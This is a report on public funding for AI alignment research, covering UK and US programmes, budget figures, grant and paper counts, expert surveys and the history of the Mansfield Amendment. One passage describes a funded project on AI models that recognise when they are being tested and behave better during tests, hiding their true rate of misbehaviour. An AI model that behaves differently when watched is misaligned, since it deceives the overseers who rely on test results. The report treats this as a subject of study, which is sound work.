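Most of these projects address society's ability to cope with AI and are only loosely related to alignment. Researchers are studying disinformation during emergencies, AI in hospitals and courts, and the skills workers may lose when machines take over part of their job. A department responsible for the economy has reason to fund training for trade union members on the risks of AI, whereas a defence agency would have little.

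One project is closer to reward design. Nick Hawes, a roboticist, and Ruth Chang, a philosopher, both at Oxford, are studying "hard choices", in which neither option is better but the two aren't equally good. Chang has long argued that such cases are common. Suppose someone can't decide between a career in law and one in music. If the two were equally good, an extra £100 a year for the lawyer would settle the matter, but it usually doesn't. Chang calls such options "on a par".

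A machine that learns from a numerical reward can't represent this directly. Any two numbers are either equal or unequal, so the machine will treat one career as better, or treat them as equal, in which case a difference of £100 would settle the choice. If Chang is right, no single number would be correct for some choices, and a machine might do better to recognise those choices and leave them to the person. Some philosophers would reply that the options only seem to be on a par because people are unsure of their own preferences. In that case, a machine that is uncertain about the reward, like the ones in the Berkeley research, may be enough.

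The other programme, the Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025 and offered between £50,000 and £200,000 per project. In *Grants*, AISI asked for research on four security problems, including attempts to get around the safeguards on AI models. It also asked for work that would not happen without its money. This condition is sensible for funding neglected subjects but hard to enforce, because applicants know more than AISI does about their other funding options.

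### Canada, Australia and researchers abroad

Canada and Australia have put public money into the Alignment Project. The Canadian AI Safety Institute and CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, joined at the launch. The AI Safety Institute in Australia's industry department had joined by February 2026. The announcements don't give the size of either contribution. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, justified his country's part much as his British colleagues did, by linking reliable AI to the country's economic future.

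A smaller government that joins a shared fund can use AISI's reviewers and its long list of research questions without first building up a staff of specialists. But it gives up some control, because the questions came from AISI. A problem that mattered mainly to Canada, such as how well safety training works in French or Inuktitut, might not have been on the list.

Researchers of any nationality could apply from any country if their institution passed the financial checks. The money went to projects in eight countries. The three projects that AISI chose to illustrate its awards are all led from outside Britain, one from LawZero in Montreal and two from American universities. The American programmes are much more restrictive. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems accepted only American institutions, and the lead researcher on an AI Forge project must be an American citizen or permanent resident.

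Each rule suits its funder's mission. If Britain's aim is to keep advanced AI from harming anyone, it benefits from good ideas from any country, since the most capable models are mostly built abroad. DARPA wants tools that give American forces an advantage, so it has reason to care who knows about them, even though it encourages teams to publish. A government that treats alignment as a shared problem can choose from a larger pool of researchers, but it has to explain to taxpayers why so much of their money goes abroad.

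According to the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, one of the British government's foreign awards will pay five of the institute's researchers to work full time for two years on whether AI models can detect when they are being tested. A model that detects a test may behave better during it than afterwards.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its testers will see misbehaviour in only 2% of their tests, a fifth of the true rate. Running more tests won't reduce this error. The researchers plan to measure how often models recognise a test and to look inside the models for signs of this recognition. They also want to find ways to change a model so that it stops distinguishing tests from ordinary tasks. Success could be difficult to confirm, since the model might just get better at hiding that it knows.

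The project is also relevant to the concern about company money. AI companies rely on tests like these when they argue that a model is safe to release, so the results could embarrass several of the programme's backers.

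## Budget figures for government AI research

Britain has published a total for each of its two main alignment programmes. The United States spends far more on AI research, but its budget has no line for alignment, so anyone who wants a figure has to estimate how much of a larger total could go to alignment. People often confuse three kinds of total: research budgets, which pay for new knowledge; procurement contracts, which buy products and services, such as software that tracks spare parts; and the running costs of a testing institute, which mostly pay people to examine models that companies have already built.

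### Research budgets

In fiscal 2025, which ran from October 2024 to September 2025, US agencies budgeted about $4.2 billion for AI research. This total combines two tables in the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), an annual report to Congress. The Defense Department had about $850 million, including $324 million for DARPA. The other $3.3 billion went to civilian agencies. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, gives the same figure for non-defence research.

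Only $2.4 billion of the total went to programmes that are mainly about AI. The rest is spending within other programmes, such as those on medical data or computer networks, that the agencies themselves reported as relevant to AI. The National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, account for 38% of the civilian total, and about three-quarters of their share is in this second category. Very little of that money is likely to go to alignment research.

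Figures for NSF's AI spending differ by source. NSF says on its website that it invests over $700 million in AI each year, while the council's tables give $890 million for fiscal 2025. The choice of definition can also determine whether spending appears to rise or fall. The White House's request for fiscal 2026 would have raised NSF's AI spending by 3% from its 2024 level, to $655 million, according to an NSF budget table, but would have cut it by 37%, to $517 million, according to the council's count.

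The totals also leave out some of the research most relevant to alignment. The council's tables have no line for IARPA, which funded TrojAI. NASA reported about $18 million for robots and autonomous systems in fiscal 2025 but counted none of it as AI, and the Defense Department counted only $3 million of its $287 million in that category as AI. Work on rovers or run-time assurance may therefore be missing from the AI total.

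Of the agencies in the tables, NSF, NASA, NIST and the Defense Department have paid for most of the American work on reward design, safe autonomy and oversight. Together they budgeted about $1.8 billion for AI research in fiscal 2025. That is the most they could have spent on alignment from their AI budgets, and the true amount must be far lower. The council names the "interpretability, controllability, and steerability" of AI systems as research aims, but they are part of one of six focus areas, and it gives no sum for any of the six.

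NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme planned to award about $10 million a year, equal to 1.2% of NSF's AI research funding in fiscal 2024 by the council's count. If all four agencies had spent the same share, the total would have been about $22 million a year. This is a very rough lower figure, and the real one could well be several times higher, because ordinary grants and defence programmes also pay for relevant work under other names.

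### Procurement contracts

Most government AI research is not military by the council's research budgets, in which the Defense Department's share is only about 20%. The department accounts for a much larger share of federal AI spending, 98.9%, according to *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, a Brookings Institution study by Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026).

The two figures measure different things. Denford and colleagues searched for federal contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description and found 1,743 that took effect between September 2023 and March 2026. Their search would include a contract for an office chatbot but miss NSF's grants, which are not contracts, and a DARPA contract for "learning-enabled cyber-physical systems" if the description didn't mention AI.

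The Defense Department's 98.9% is also a share of what the contracts could eventually be worth, not of what the government has agreed to pay. The contracts had a potential value of $91.8 billion, including $90.7 billion for the Defense Department. The government had committed only $7.2 billion, or about 8%. Much of the potential value is in contracts that set a price for each order separately, so the government may never spend it. If a department signs a contract with a limit of $10 billion and orders $50 million of software, the study counts it as $10 billion. The Defense Department had 76% of the contracts by number.

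The study shows who buys AI and how fast the military's purchases are growing, but it can't show who funds AI research, let alone alignment research.

### The cost of testing

CAISI, the government's centre for AI testing, has a tiny budget by comparison. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Science Survives Existential Threat From Trump Budget* reports that the amount was the same in the two previous years, and that NIST received another $45 million for its other AI research and measurement.

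The White House wants to expand the centre. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides by NIST officials, puts the request for fiscal 2027 at $28 million, up from $11 million. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing for a hearing, puts it at $27 million. In June 2026 the committee unanimously approved a bill that would allow Congress to give the centre $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that too little and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

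Most of the new money would pay for studies of leading Chinese models and for tests of commercial models, including tests of whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. These tests may reveal that a model is misaligned, but a larger CAISI budget would not necessarily pay for any research on how to prevent misalignment.

### Alignment programmes, charities and companies

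Programmes that explicitly fund alignment are easier to compare, although their figures cover different periods and some of them overlap.

| Source of money | Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US civilian agencies | $3.3 billion | Fiscal 2025 | All AI research outside defence |
| US Defense Department | $850 million | Fiscal 2025 | AI research that it reports, including DARPA's |
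| NSF | Over $700 million | Each year | AI research by its own count; part of the civilian total |
| US AI contracts | $7.2 billion committed | September 2023 to March 2026 | Purchases whose description mentions AI |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | Testing and standards |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million planned | Two fiscal years | Safety research, partly with charities' money |
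| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Whole programme, from 2024 | Mathematical proofs of safety, now mainly for cybersecurity |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | First round, 2025–26 | Alignment grants, partly with money from companies and charities |
| Open Philanthropy | About $12 million | 2024 | Technical alignment and oversight |
| OpenAI | £5.6 million | 2026 | Its grant to the Alignment Project, included in the £27 million |
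| Private US investment in AI | Over $109 billion | 2024 | Mostly later-stage research and products |

The estimate for Open Philanthropy comes from *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, a July 2025 news article in Transformer. Transformer gets most of its funding from Open Philanthropy, which it describes as the largest charitable funder in the field. At the article's exchange rate, the Alignment Project's £27 million is about $36 million. Spread over two years, that would be $18 million a year, 50% more than Open Philanthropy spent in 2024. Open Philanthropy may have increased its spending since then.

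The leading AI companies don't seem to publish what they spend on safety research. Most of that spending probably goes to salaries and computing, which their accounts don't separate from other research. The $109 billion of private investment that CSIS reports can't be used instead, because it covers all kinds of AI.

These sums are small enough that a modest change in priorities would matter a lot. One per cent of the civilian AI research budget is $33 million a year, nearly three times what Open Philanthropy spent on technical alignment in 2024.

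### How stable the money is

The White House has asked Congress two years in a row to cut NSF's budget by more than half. Congress refused for fiscal 2026 and provided $8.75 billion, about 3% less than the year before. That was $4.8 billion more than the White House had requested, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats.

For fiscal 2027 the White House requested $3.96 billion for NSF. NSF estimated that at that level it would fund 7% of competitive proposals instead of 18%. In 2021 its director at the time told Congress that NSF was already funding only half of the research that deserved support.

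Congress again seems unlikely to agree to the full cut. In May 2026 a House committee approved $7 billion, a cut of 20% (AERA, *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF*, 2026). In November, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reported that senators had proposed a modest increase. The government has meanwhile been running on a temporary budget that expires on 11 December (Smith, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, 2026).

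AI would escape most of the proposed cut. The request for fiscal 2027 includes $655 million for AI at NSF, which would raise AI's share of the agency's budget from about 8% to 17%. However, the request protects only work that NSF classes as AI. A mathematician or psychologist whose research bears on alignment might have to compete for funding from a much smaller programme.

Researchers can also lose money they have already won. The government cancelled research grants in 2025, although *AI and quantum science take centre stage under Trump*, a news article reposted by Briefly, says AI was treated more gently than many other fields. Congress has since given grant holders some protection. Roll Call reported in *Senate’s funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026) that the Senate's temporary budget blocked an administration rule on grants. But the budget did not restrict "pocket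 rescissions", in which the White House asks to cancel money so late in the fiscal year that it expires before Congress has to respond. In November the Stand Up for Science Foundation, a campaign group, warned in *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* that research agencies would remain exposed to delays and diverted funds without stronger protection.

Meanwhile, funding for the use of AI in science is growing. In July 2026 federal agencies committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, which the Energy Department leads. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) describes the mission as an effort to speed up research with AI across 278 projects. That headline could mislead readers looking for alignment funding, because the mission is about using AI for science. On the day of the commitment, the president's science adviser told Congress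 that total federal research funding would fall in 2027, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026).

### What governments should pay for

The usual argument for public funding is that companies underinvest in research when most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a method for detecting deception in AI models would cost a company $10 million to develop, and would save that company $6 million and everyone else $30 million. The company would lose $4 million, so it would probably not develop the method, even though the total benefit is more than three times the cost. CSIS applies this argument to interpretability, cybersecurity and privacy.

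The argument is stronger for research that a company has little reason to publish, such as evidence that its models behave differently during safety tests, than for interpretability, which the leading AI companies already study. In supporting a national computing resource for academic researchers, Obernolte raised the related worry that advanced AI research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies.

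SCSP (2024), a think tank that wants more federal spending on AI, argues that public funders can also wait longer for results. It says NSF's support for reinforcement learning in the 1980s helped lead to modern chatbots. Similarly, researchers still use NASA's difference reward more than 25 years after its development, longer than any company would have had much reason to wait.

Critics of public funding can argue that AI changes too quickly for government. In June 2026, NIST officials were already preparing their budget request for fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027. If an urgent problem had come up that month, they would have waited more than 15 months for new money, unless Congress made an exception or they moved money from other work. Even ARIA, which moves faster than most agencies, dropped its £18 million competition for machine learning because companies were about to overtake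 the work.

Governments can be quicker when they already have the money. The Alignment Project, for example, announced its awards about seven months after its launch. Speed also matters less for some questions. A method for testing this year's models may be useless by the time a grant arrives, but a theorem about when a weak judge can trust a stronger expert should still hold.

Political interference is a more serious objection in the United States. In April 2026 President Trump dismissed all 22 members of NSF's National Science Board, and all the seats were still empty in July. CAISI's director resigned that month after three months in the job, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). By November the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety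 are reporting to the White House* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) added that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A testing centre is much less useful if the public can't see its results or be sure it reached them independently.

Congress has so far protected most of NSF's budget, so university research has suffered less than it would have under the White House's requests. But a professor deciding whether to take on a doctoral student for five years has to consider the requests as well as the final budgets. Private money would not remove the problem, because companies and charities have their own interests and can also change their minds. Researchers are safer with several independent funders. The Alignment Project already provides some of this protection, since its British grants to projects at American universities do not depend on a vote in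 Congress.

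## Counts of grants by subject

A budget table can show how much an agency spends on AI but not which problems the money goes to. To find that out, someone has to read the grants. Only a few researchers have tried, and most of them treated AI as a single subject.

### NSF's grants from 2018 to 2022

The most useful count for safety research is the Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues*, a think tank's study of grants from NSF's computing directorate, which is the agency's main funder of AI research. The researchers worked in three steps:

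1. They searched NSF's public award database for terms such as "machine learning", "computer vision" and "reinforcement learning". This gave them about 1,000 grants for each fiscal year from 2018 to 2022, many of which turned out not to be about AI.
2. They picked 100 grants at random from each year.
3. They read the titles and abstracts of all 500 and gave each grant a main purpose, plus a second or third if the project had several aims.

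Grants counted as "trustworthy AI" if their purpose was interpretability, fairness, privacy or robustness (making systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions). The remaining grants aimed to make AI more capable, applied it to another field, or were unrelated to AI.

The researchers estimated that trustworthy AI received between 10% and 15% of the directorate's AI money each year, with no clear trend. Including grants that had trustworthy AI as only a second or third aim raised the estimate to about 18%.

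| Main purpose | Estimated share of AI grant money |
|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | About 6% |
| Interpretability | About 2% |
| Fairness | About 2% |
| Privacy | Rose from 0.1% to about 5% (summary), or from under 1% to over 6% (main text) |

The study gives different figures for privacy in its summary and main text, and doesn't explain why. Both show a steep rise, but neither is reliable enough to quote alone.

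NSF's programmes devoted to trustworthy AI, including Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, came to about $20 million a year out of nearly $800 million, or 2.5%. If the estimate of 10–15% is roughly right, about three-quarters or more of the relevant money went out through ordinary grants, and a count of only the special programmes would have missed it.

Trustworthy AI differs from alignment, however, and the study has no category for reward design or oversight. A robust robot can still pursue the wrong goal, so research like *Inverse Reward Design* doesn't fit easily under robustness. A reader could equally file it under capabilities, which covered anything that made AI better at a task. The search terms included "reinforcement learning", so the 5,000 or so grants probably contain some work on rewards, but the published totals don't list it separately. Oversight research could be missing altogether,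 because a psychologist who studies when nurses ignore an alarm may never use any of the search terms.

### What a sample of 100 can show

The 2% figures depend on very few grants. Suppose someone draws 100 grants at random and finds 2 on interpretability. The true share among all the grants, p, might be higher or lower than 2%. By a standard rule, p is consistent with the sample at the 95% level if

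|0.02 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/100)

The left side is the gap between the sample share and the true share. The right side is the largest gap that chance would normally produce. The rule allows any p from about 0.5% to 7%, so interpretability's true share might have been tiny or as large as robustness's appeared to be.

| Relevant grants | Share in the sample | True shares that fit |
|---|---|---|
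| 2 of 100 | 2% | 0.5% to 7% |
| 10 of 500 | 2% | 1% to 4% |
| 12 of 100 | 12% | 7% to 20% |
| 60 of 500 | 12% | 9% to 15% |

The Federation of American Scientists did not expect a larger sample to change the proportions massively. That is reasonable for the five-year total, but not for a subject with two grants a year. The lack of a trend is also weak evidence that the share stayed constant, because a sample of this size would not reliably show a rise from 10% to 15%. Even the rise in privacy grants may be due to chance. If the first sample of 100 had 1 privacy grant and the last had 6, a difference that large would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

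The real uncertainty is greater than the table shows because the researchers removed the grants that weren't about AI, leaving fewer than 100 a year. If they removed half, 1 relevant grant among the remaining 50 would be consistent with a true share of 0.4% to 10.5%.

The study also measures money, whereas the rule applies to numbers of grants. Suppose a sample contains 49 grants of $500,000 and one of $20 million for a new institute on trustworthy AI. The institute is 2% of the grants but 45% of the money, so the estimate would change greatly if the sample missed it. The intervals are therefore only a guide, and they probably understate the uncertainty.

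### Defence and industry

*Spurring Science* (Schoeberl and Dohmen, 2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covered far more grants in much less detail. It used a commercial database of 235,692 grants from 45 federal agencies, all starting between January 2017 and May 2023. The database sorts grants into fields automatically and put 19,459 of them, about 8%, under AI.

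NSF gave the most AI grants, about 8,800, but AI made up a much larger share of the defence agencies' grants. It accounted for 13% of NSF's grants, 28% of the navy's, about a quarter of the army's and the air force's, and more than 30% of DARPA's. The navy gave 2,300 AI grants, and the National Institutes of Health gave 2,000, which was 2% of its total.

Companies received 23% of AI grants, compared with 6% of grants in all other fields combined. Defence agencies were especially likely to fund companies. Most of these companies do not build leading AI models. Schoeberl and Dohmen found staff numbers for about 61% of the companies, and 78% of those had 100 employees or fewer.

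The number of AI grants stayed at around 3,200 a year throughout the period, even though AI was advancing quickly. About 61% of the institutions and companies that received an AI grant had received one before. That may make it harder for a new subject to get started, although the figure for grants in all fields was higher, at 70%.

These counts don't show how much went to safety research. The database's category is "Artificial Intelligence and Image Processing", so a grant to sharpen satellite photographs counts the same as a grant to stop a robot from misreading its instructions. Schoeberl and Dohmen write that someone still needs to find out which topics within AI each agency funds. Their data also leave out procurement contracts, which fund most of DARPA's research.

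### Counts since 2024

More recent counts of awards don't fill this gap. *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* (2026) covers 58,746 medical projects from fiscal 2025, but it counts those that use AI as a tool and sorts them by purpose, such as predicting risk or combining data.

*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) used a language model to label the titles of 4,414 NSF computing awards, then merged the labels into 46 domains. "Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning" received 23.1% of the labels, the largest share. But the awards were chosen to train an AI system, not to represent NSF's spending, and the domain is too broad to separate safety research from other AI work. The model's first pass produced 4,300 narrower labels, which someone could search for alignment topics.

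No one seems to have published a count of any government's awards by alignment topic since 2024. Britain's Alignment Project is small enough to review project by project, but it is only one programme.

### Counts of papers

Papers are easier to count than grants because conferences publish all their papers in one place. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify 55,794 papers from the three main machine-learning conferences by title and abstract, and counted 2,328 as AI safety. The share of papers on safety rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, most sharply between 2023 and 2024.

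*Whose Safety?* (2026) found similar growth in a different set of conferences, from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Research on racial harm did not grow with it, so a rising total for safety does not mean that every subject is growing. At the four machine-learning venues in that study, only 30 of 3,307 papers on safety and ethics focused on race.

The definition of safety also greatly affects the count. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported an estimate from Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory that 2% of AI research, mostly from before 2022, was about safety, whereas the conference count gives 0.3% for 2019. The two cover different papers, but the Georgetown definition is probably broader too. In the Observatory's *Who cares about trust?*, searches for "trustworthy AI" and "AI safety" each found about 30,000 articles from five years, but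 the two sets were not identical. The Federation's figures for trustworthy AI could therefore cover quite different grants from a count of safety grants, even if the totals matched.

Papers are also an imperfect guide to funding. A theorist may need little more than a salary, while a team that tests autonomous aircraft may spend millions of dollars and publish only two papers. Many safety researchers also publish on blogs or at workshops. The conference count includes only nine papers on AI control in alignment researchers' narrower sense, although this is an active field.

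### What experts would fund

A subject may get little money because it deserves little, so a count of grants can't show that it is neglected without some judgement of how much it matters. Several surveys have asked experts for that judgement.

For *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues divided research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate those they knew. Only 53 did. They scored each area from 1 to 5 on whether solving its main problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm (over 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage), and on whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues then multiplied each area's two average scores, for a maximum of 25.

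The raters ranked practical testing and monitoring highest. Oversight of AI agents came fourth, with a score of 19.7 and unusually close agreement among raters. Three areas on interacting AI systems were in the top 11. Formal verification came 54th, and robustness to small changes in the input came 65th.

The order is less precise than it looks. The top area, predicting what larger models will be able to do, got its importance score of 5 from only three people. If a fourth had given it a 3, its overall score would have fallen from 21.25 to 19.1, putting it joint fourth. O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly people who had published in these areas, so some may have favoured their own subject. Only one respondent gave government as their main affiliation.

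The survey also had no question about how much money each area already receives. The answers about an extra $10 million give some indication, because extra money usually achieves more in areas that have little, but an area can also score well because the work is easy.

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, from February 2026, asked 59 people attending a summit on threats to humanity's survival more directly where resources should go. They could choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14, below advocacy and policy. On a separate question, 73% wanted more work on the danger that people will use AI to seize power, but respondents leaned slightly against more work on misaligned AI.

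The question was about a community that depends heavily on private donors, and its members may think that their own money has already gone to alignment. The result therefore doesn't mean that governments spend too much on it. One commenter also objected that the organisers had invited people from a single intellectual cluster and given them essays that argued for some of the results. An organiser replied that many people had probably answered before reading the essays.

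Summit attendees who wrote essays broadly agreed that the field has a greater shortage of talented people than of money. If they are right, agencies might do more good with fellowships than with project grants.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) used interviews and a workshop of 14 people to rank problems by importance and cost-effectiveness. Funders most need to know cost-effectiveness, but the exercise covered security, which only partly overlaps with alignment.

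### Little funded, renamed or paid for elsewhere

The table compares the grants, the papers and the 2025 survey, which had enough answers to rank 76 areas.

| Subject | NSF computing money for AI, 2018–22 | Conference safety papers, 2019–26 | Rank in the 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | About 6% | 298 on adversarial robustness | 65th for adversarial robustness |
| Interpretability | About 2% | 657 | 13th for testing and applying methods, 60th for analysing features and circuits |
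| Oversight | No category | 164 on scalable oversight, 53 on monitoring | 4th for monitoring agents, 32nd for debate |
| Reward design | No category | No separate category | 63rd for recursive reward modelling |
| Groups of AI systems | No category | 45 | 7th, 8th and 11th |
| Safety of robots and other non-language systems | No category | No separate category | Too few answers |

Interpretability received little money from NSF, but other funders pay for much of the work on it. It is the largest subject among the conference papers, and leading AI companies also study it. The subject as a whole isn't neglected, though a professor who wants to work on it may still struggle to get a grant.

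Company research is also concentrated on a few topics. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted papers on generative AI up to March 2025 and found that about 20% of companies' papers were on safety and reliability, compared with 14% of universities' papers. The companies worked mostly on alignment and on testing models before release, and published much less on problems that arise after release. A public funder would therefore probably add more by funding studies of AI in use than by funding another method for training chatbots.

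Robot safety has mostly been funded under other names. NASA, the Air Force and DARPA have funded run-time assurance and verification for decades. Anyone relying on the survey alone would miss the field, because the survey dropped the category after too few people answered. Respondents who work on language models would have had little to say about it.

Some work on reward design has also been renamed, as with NASA's "collective intelligence", and companies now pay for some of it. The experts surveyed don't treat it as urgent either. Recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people judge the output of more capable ones, ranked 63rd. However, the survey had no area for the basic question of how to specify a reward that captures what people want. The closest area, on handling goals that people have specified incompletely, ranked 26th.

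Research on groups of interacting AI systems is the subject most likely to be truly neglected. The experts rated it highly, but it accounts for only 2% of the safety papers. Some relevant work may be filed under robot teams or drone swarms, as NASA's difference reward was. But results about rovers with a shared score won't be enough to predict what happens when thousands of language-model agents work for owners who want different things.

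It is harder to judge whether there is too little research on the oversight of AI agents. The experts want more, but the grant counts have no separate category for it, so the counts can't show whether the experts are right. DARPA and AISI have both begun to request such research, which suggests that they also saw a gap.

The misuse of obedient AI is the subject on which the records most clearly match the experts' view that more work is needed. The summit's respondents wanted more research on people using AI to take power, and none of AI Forge's original 15 challenges is about when a machine should refuse an order. A defence agency is unlikely to sponsor that research, so a science agency or a charity would probably have to pay for it.

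An agency may also offer money for a subject and get few good proposals, which neither kind of evidence captures well. This may have happened with reward misspecification in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. More money alone wouldn't fix a shortage of applicants.

### When the words change

Every count that starts with a keyword search depends on people continuing to use the same words. Two figures describe how well a search works. Its precision is the share of its results that are relevant, and its recall is the share of all the relevant items that it finds. They give a way to correct the count:

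true number = results × precision ÷ recall

Precision is easy to measure by reading the search results, but recall is much harder because it depends on items the search did not find.

Bateyko and Levy (2025), in *One Bad NOFO?*, provide a rare measurement of how well keyword searches find AI funding notices. They collected 40,514 notices from American civilian agencies, excluding NSF, and searched the full texts for terms such as "machine learning". They got 633 results and judged 407 of them relevant, a precision of 64%. They then searched only the short public summaries of those 407 notices and found an AI term in 68. Searching summaries therefore had a recall of at most 17%, since the full-text search must have missed some relevant notices that used none of the terms.

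They also looked up spending records for the same programmes. About a third of the 55 programme listings with spending in fiscal 2024 had no record that mentioned AI. Some grant holders under those listings may not have used it.

Low recall distorts trends little if it stays constant, but it can shift as vocabulary changes. Bateyko and Levy note that earlier notices may have used "big data" for similar technology. Suppose an agency funds 100 relevant projects every year, and 80 of the abstracts contain "artificial intelligence". If half of such abstracts use a new term instead the next year, the same search finds only 40, and funding seems to have halved although it hasn't changed.

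Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) on 29 September, requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and "AI" with "SI". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order applies to websites, reports, policy documents and official letters, but not to statutes.

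The order keeps the old legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, so the term "super intelligence" now includes spam filters. Existing legal definitions stay in place for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*), but they may change because the president also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*).

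Agencies have so far used both the old and new terms. The Energy Department announced awards for "Super Intelligence" in science, but Giella found that half of the 12 projects it listed from its Office of Science have "AI" in their names. On NSF's renamed page, the link to find "funding in SI" still searches for "artificial intelligence". California's governor has told state agencies to keep the old term. Researchers write their own titles and abstracts, and some will use the new term to please a funder while others avoid it.

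Searching for both terms solves only part of the problem. "SI" also stands for the international system of units, and a search that ignores capitalization will match "Si", the symbol for silicon. A more serious problem for alignment is that "superintelligence" already had another meaning, an intellect far beyond any human's. In 2025, searching grant abstracts for that word would have been a reasonable way to find research on controlling very advanced AI. By 2027, the same search may mostly return projects on other subjects, such as predicting crop yields.

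Programme codes such as "SLES" change less than the general vocabulary, so they remain useful for finding awards. Researchers can also estimate a search's recall by reading a random sample of the grants it did not return.

It would be better to have a language model read every NSF abstract since 2018 and sort it by alignment topic, with people checking a sample, than to rely on keywords. The Federation's researchers could read only 500 abstracts by hand, but a language model has already classified more than 50,000 conference papers. This method would remove the sampling error, include the missing categories and handle most changes of wording. It would help less with defence agencies and with any award that has no detailed abstract. Bateyko and Levy found that public spending records are often too short or vague to show whether a grant involved AI.

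## Studies of whether funders change what scientists work on

Even a complete count of grants wouldn't show whether the money changed anyone's work. Suppose an agency offers grants for safe AI, and one goes to a professor who has spent ten years designing controllers for drones. She might continue the same work and call it safety research, apply her existing methods to a problem the agency listed, or take up a subject she would otherwise never have studied. The grant could have the same title in all three cases.

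Historians and economists have tried to tell these cases apart. Most of their evidence comes from physics and medicine, but one of the best-documented episodes involves AI.

### The Mansfield Amendment

In November 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress barred the Defense Department from funding research without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The rule, named after Senator Mike Mansfield, also covered projects already under way, so it is a rare chance to study what happens when a funder suddenly has to ask researchers it already supports for something new.

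Mansfield asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to check how the department had applied the law. GAO's *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* gives these results for basic research:

| Who reviewed the projects | Projects reviewed | Disqualified |
|---|---|---|
| Army | 1,579 | 64 (4%) |
| Navy | 2,493 | 219 (9%) |
| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 (8%) |
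| Defense Atomic Support Agency | 258 | 0 |
| ARPA, as DARPA was called until 1972 | 403 | 0 |

ARPA's director told Congress that he had steered the agency's projects towards defence before the law passed, but the auditors doubted that all of them qualified. For example, one project was to spend nearly $9.6 million on computing tools for behavioural scientists, which seemed to them more like work for NSF.

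Much of the response consisted of rewriting project descriptions. Officials in the military services told the auditors that the "proper phrases" could make nearly any project relevant to a military mission. The Navy's reviewers had a category for projects whose title or stated aim failed the relevance test but could be revised to pass.

The Air Force did make some real cuts, disqualifying 26 of its 27 nuclear physics projects. But the disqualified projects accounted for only about 2% of the year's basic research money, and some of the scientists could continue without that funding. When the Air Force dropped a study of rabies vaccines, for example, the researcher already had money for rabies research from the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

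The leading AI laboratories also did fairly well in the first years. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing, reports that ARPA's funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell, but that demands for interim reports and tangible results grew. The laboratories had previously enjoyed extraordinary freedom. Roland's *Strategic Computing* (2002) quotes Allen Newell, an AI pioneer at Carnegie Mellon, recalling of ARPA's grants in the 1960s that "that was our money now". Larry Roberts, who ran ARPA's computing office when the amendment passed, said the office's submissions to Congress on AI were written "so that the possible impact was emphasized, not the theoretical considerations". Nilsson's *Understanding Queries and Signals* (2013) says such descriptions cushioned the amendment's effect until about the mid-1970s.

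The work itself changed more slowly. Roberts said he also had to fund more development relative to research so that he could defend the mix. Congress repealed the amendment after a year, but the department kept the policies it had adopted to comply with it. George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, wanted every proposal to include milestones and a measure of success. DARPA also moved money out of robotics after two sceptical reviews of AI. Between 1984 and 1988, applied work grew from 22% to 46% of federal AI research funding, even excluding DARPA's large Strategic Computing Program. The National Research Council warns that these budget categories are somewhat arbitrary, so part of this change may be relabelling too.

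It is hard to say how much of the shift the amendment caused, because the cost of the war, the sceptical reviews and Heilmeier's own views all pushed in the same direction. The leading laboratories were also unusually dependent on one agency. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that membership of the main American professional group for AI grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, a period many histories describe as a slump.

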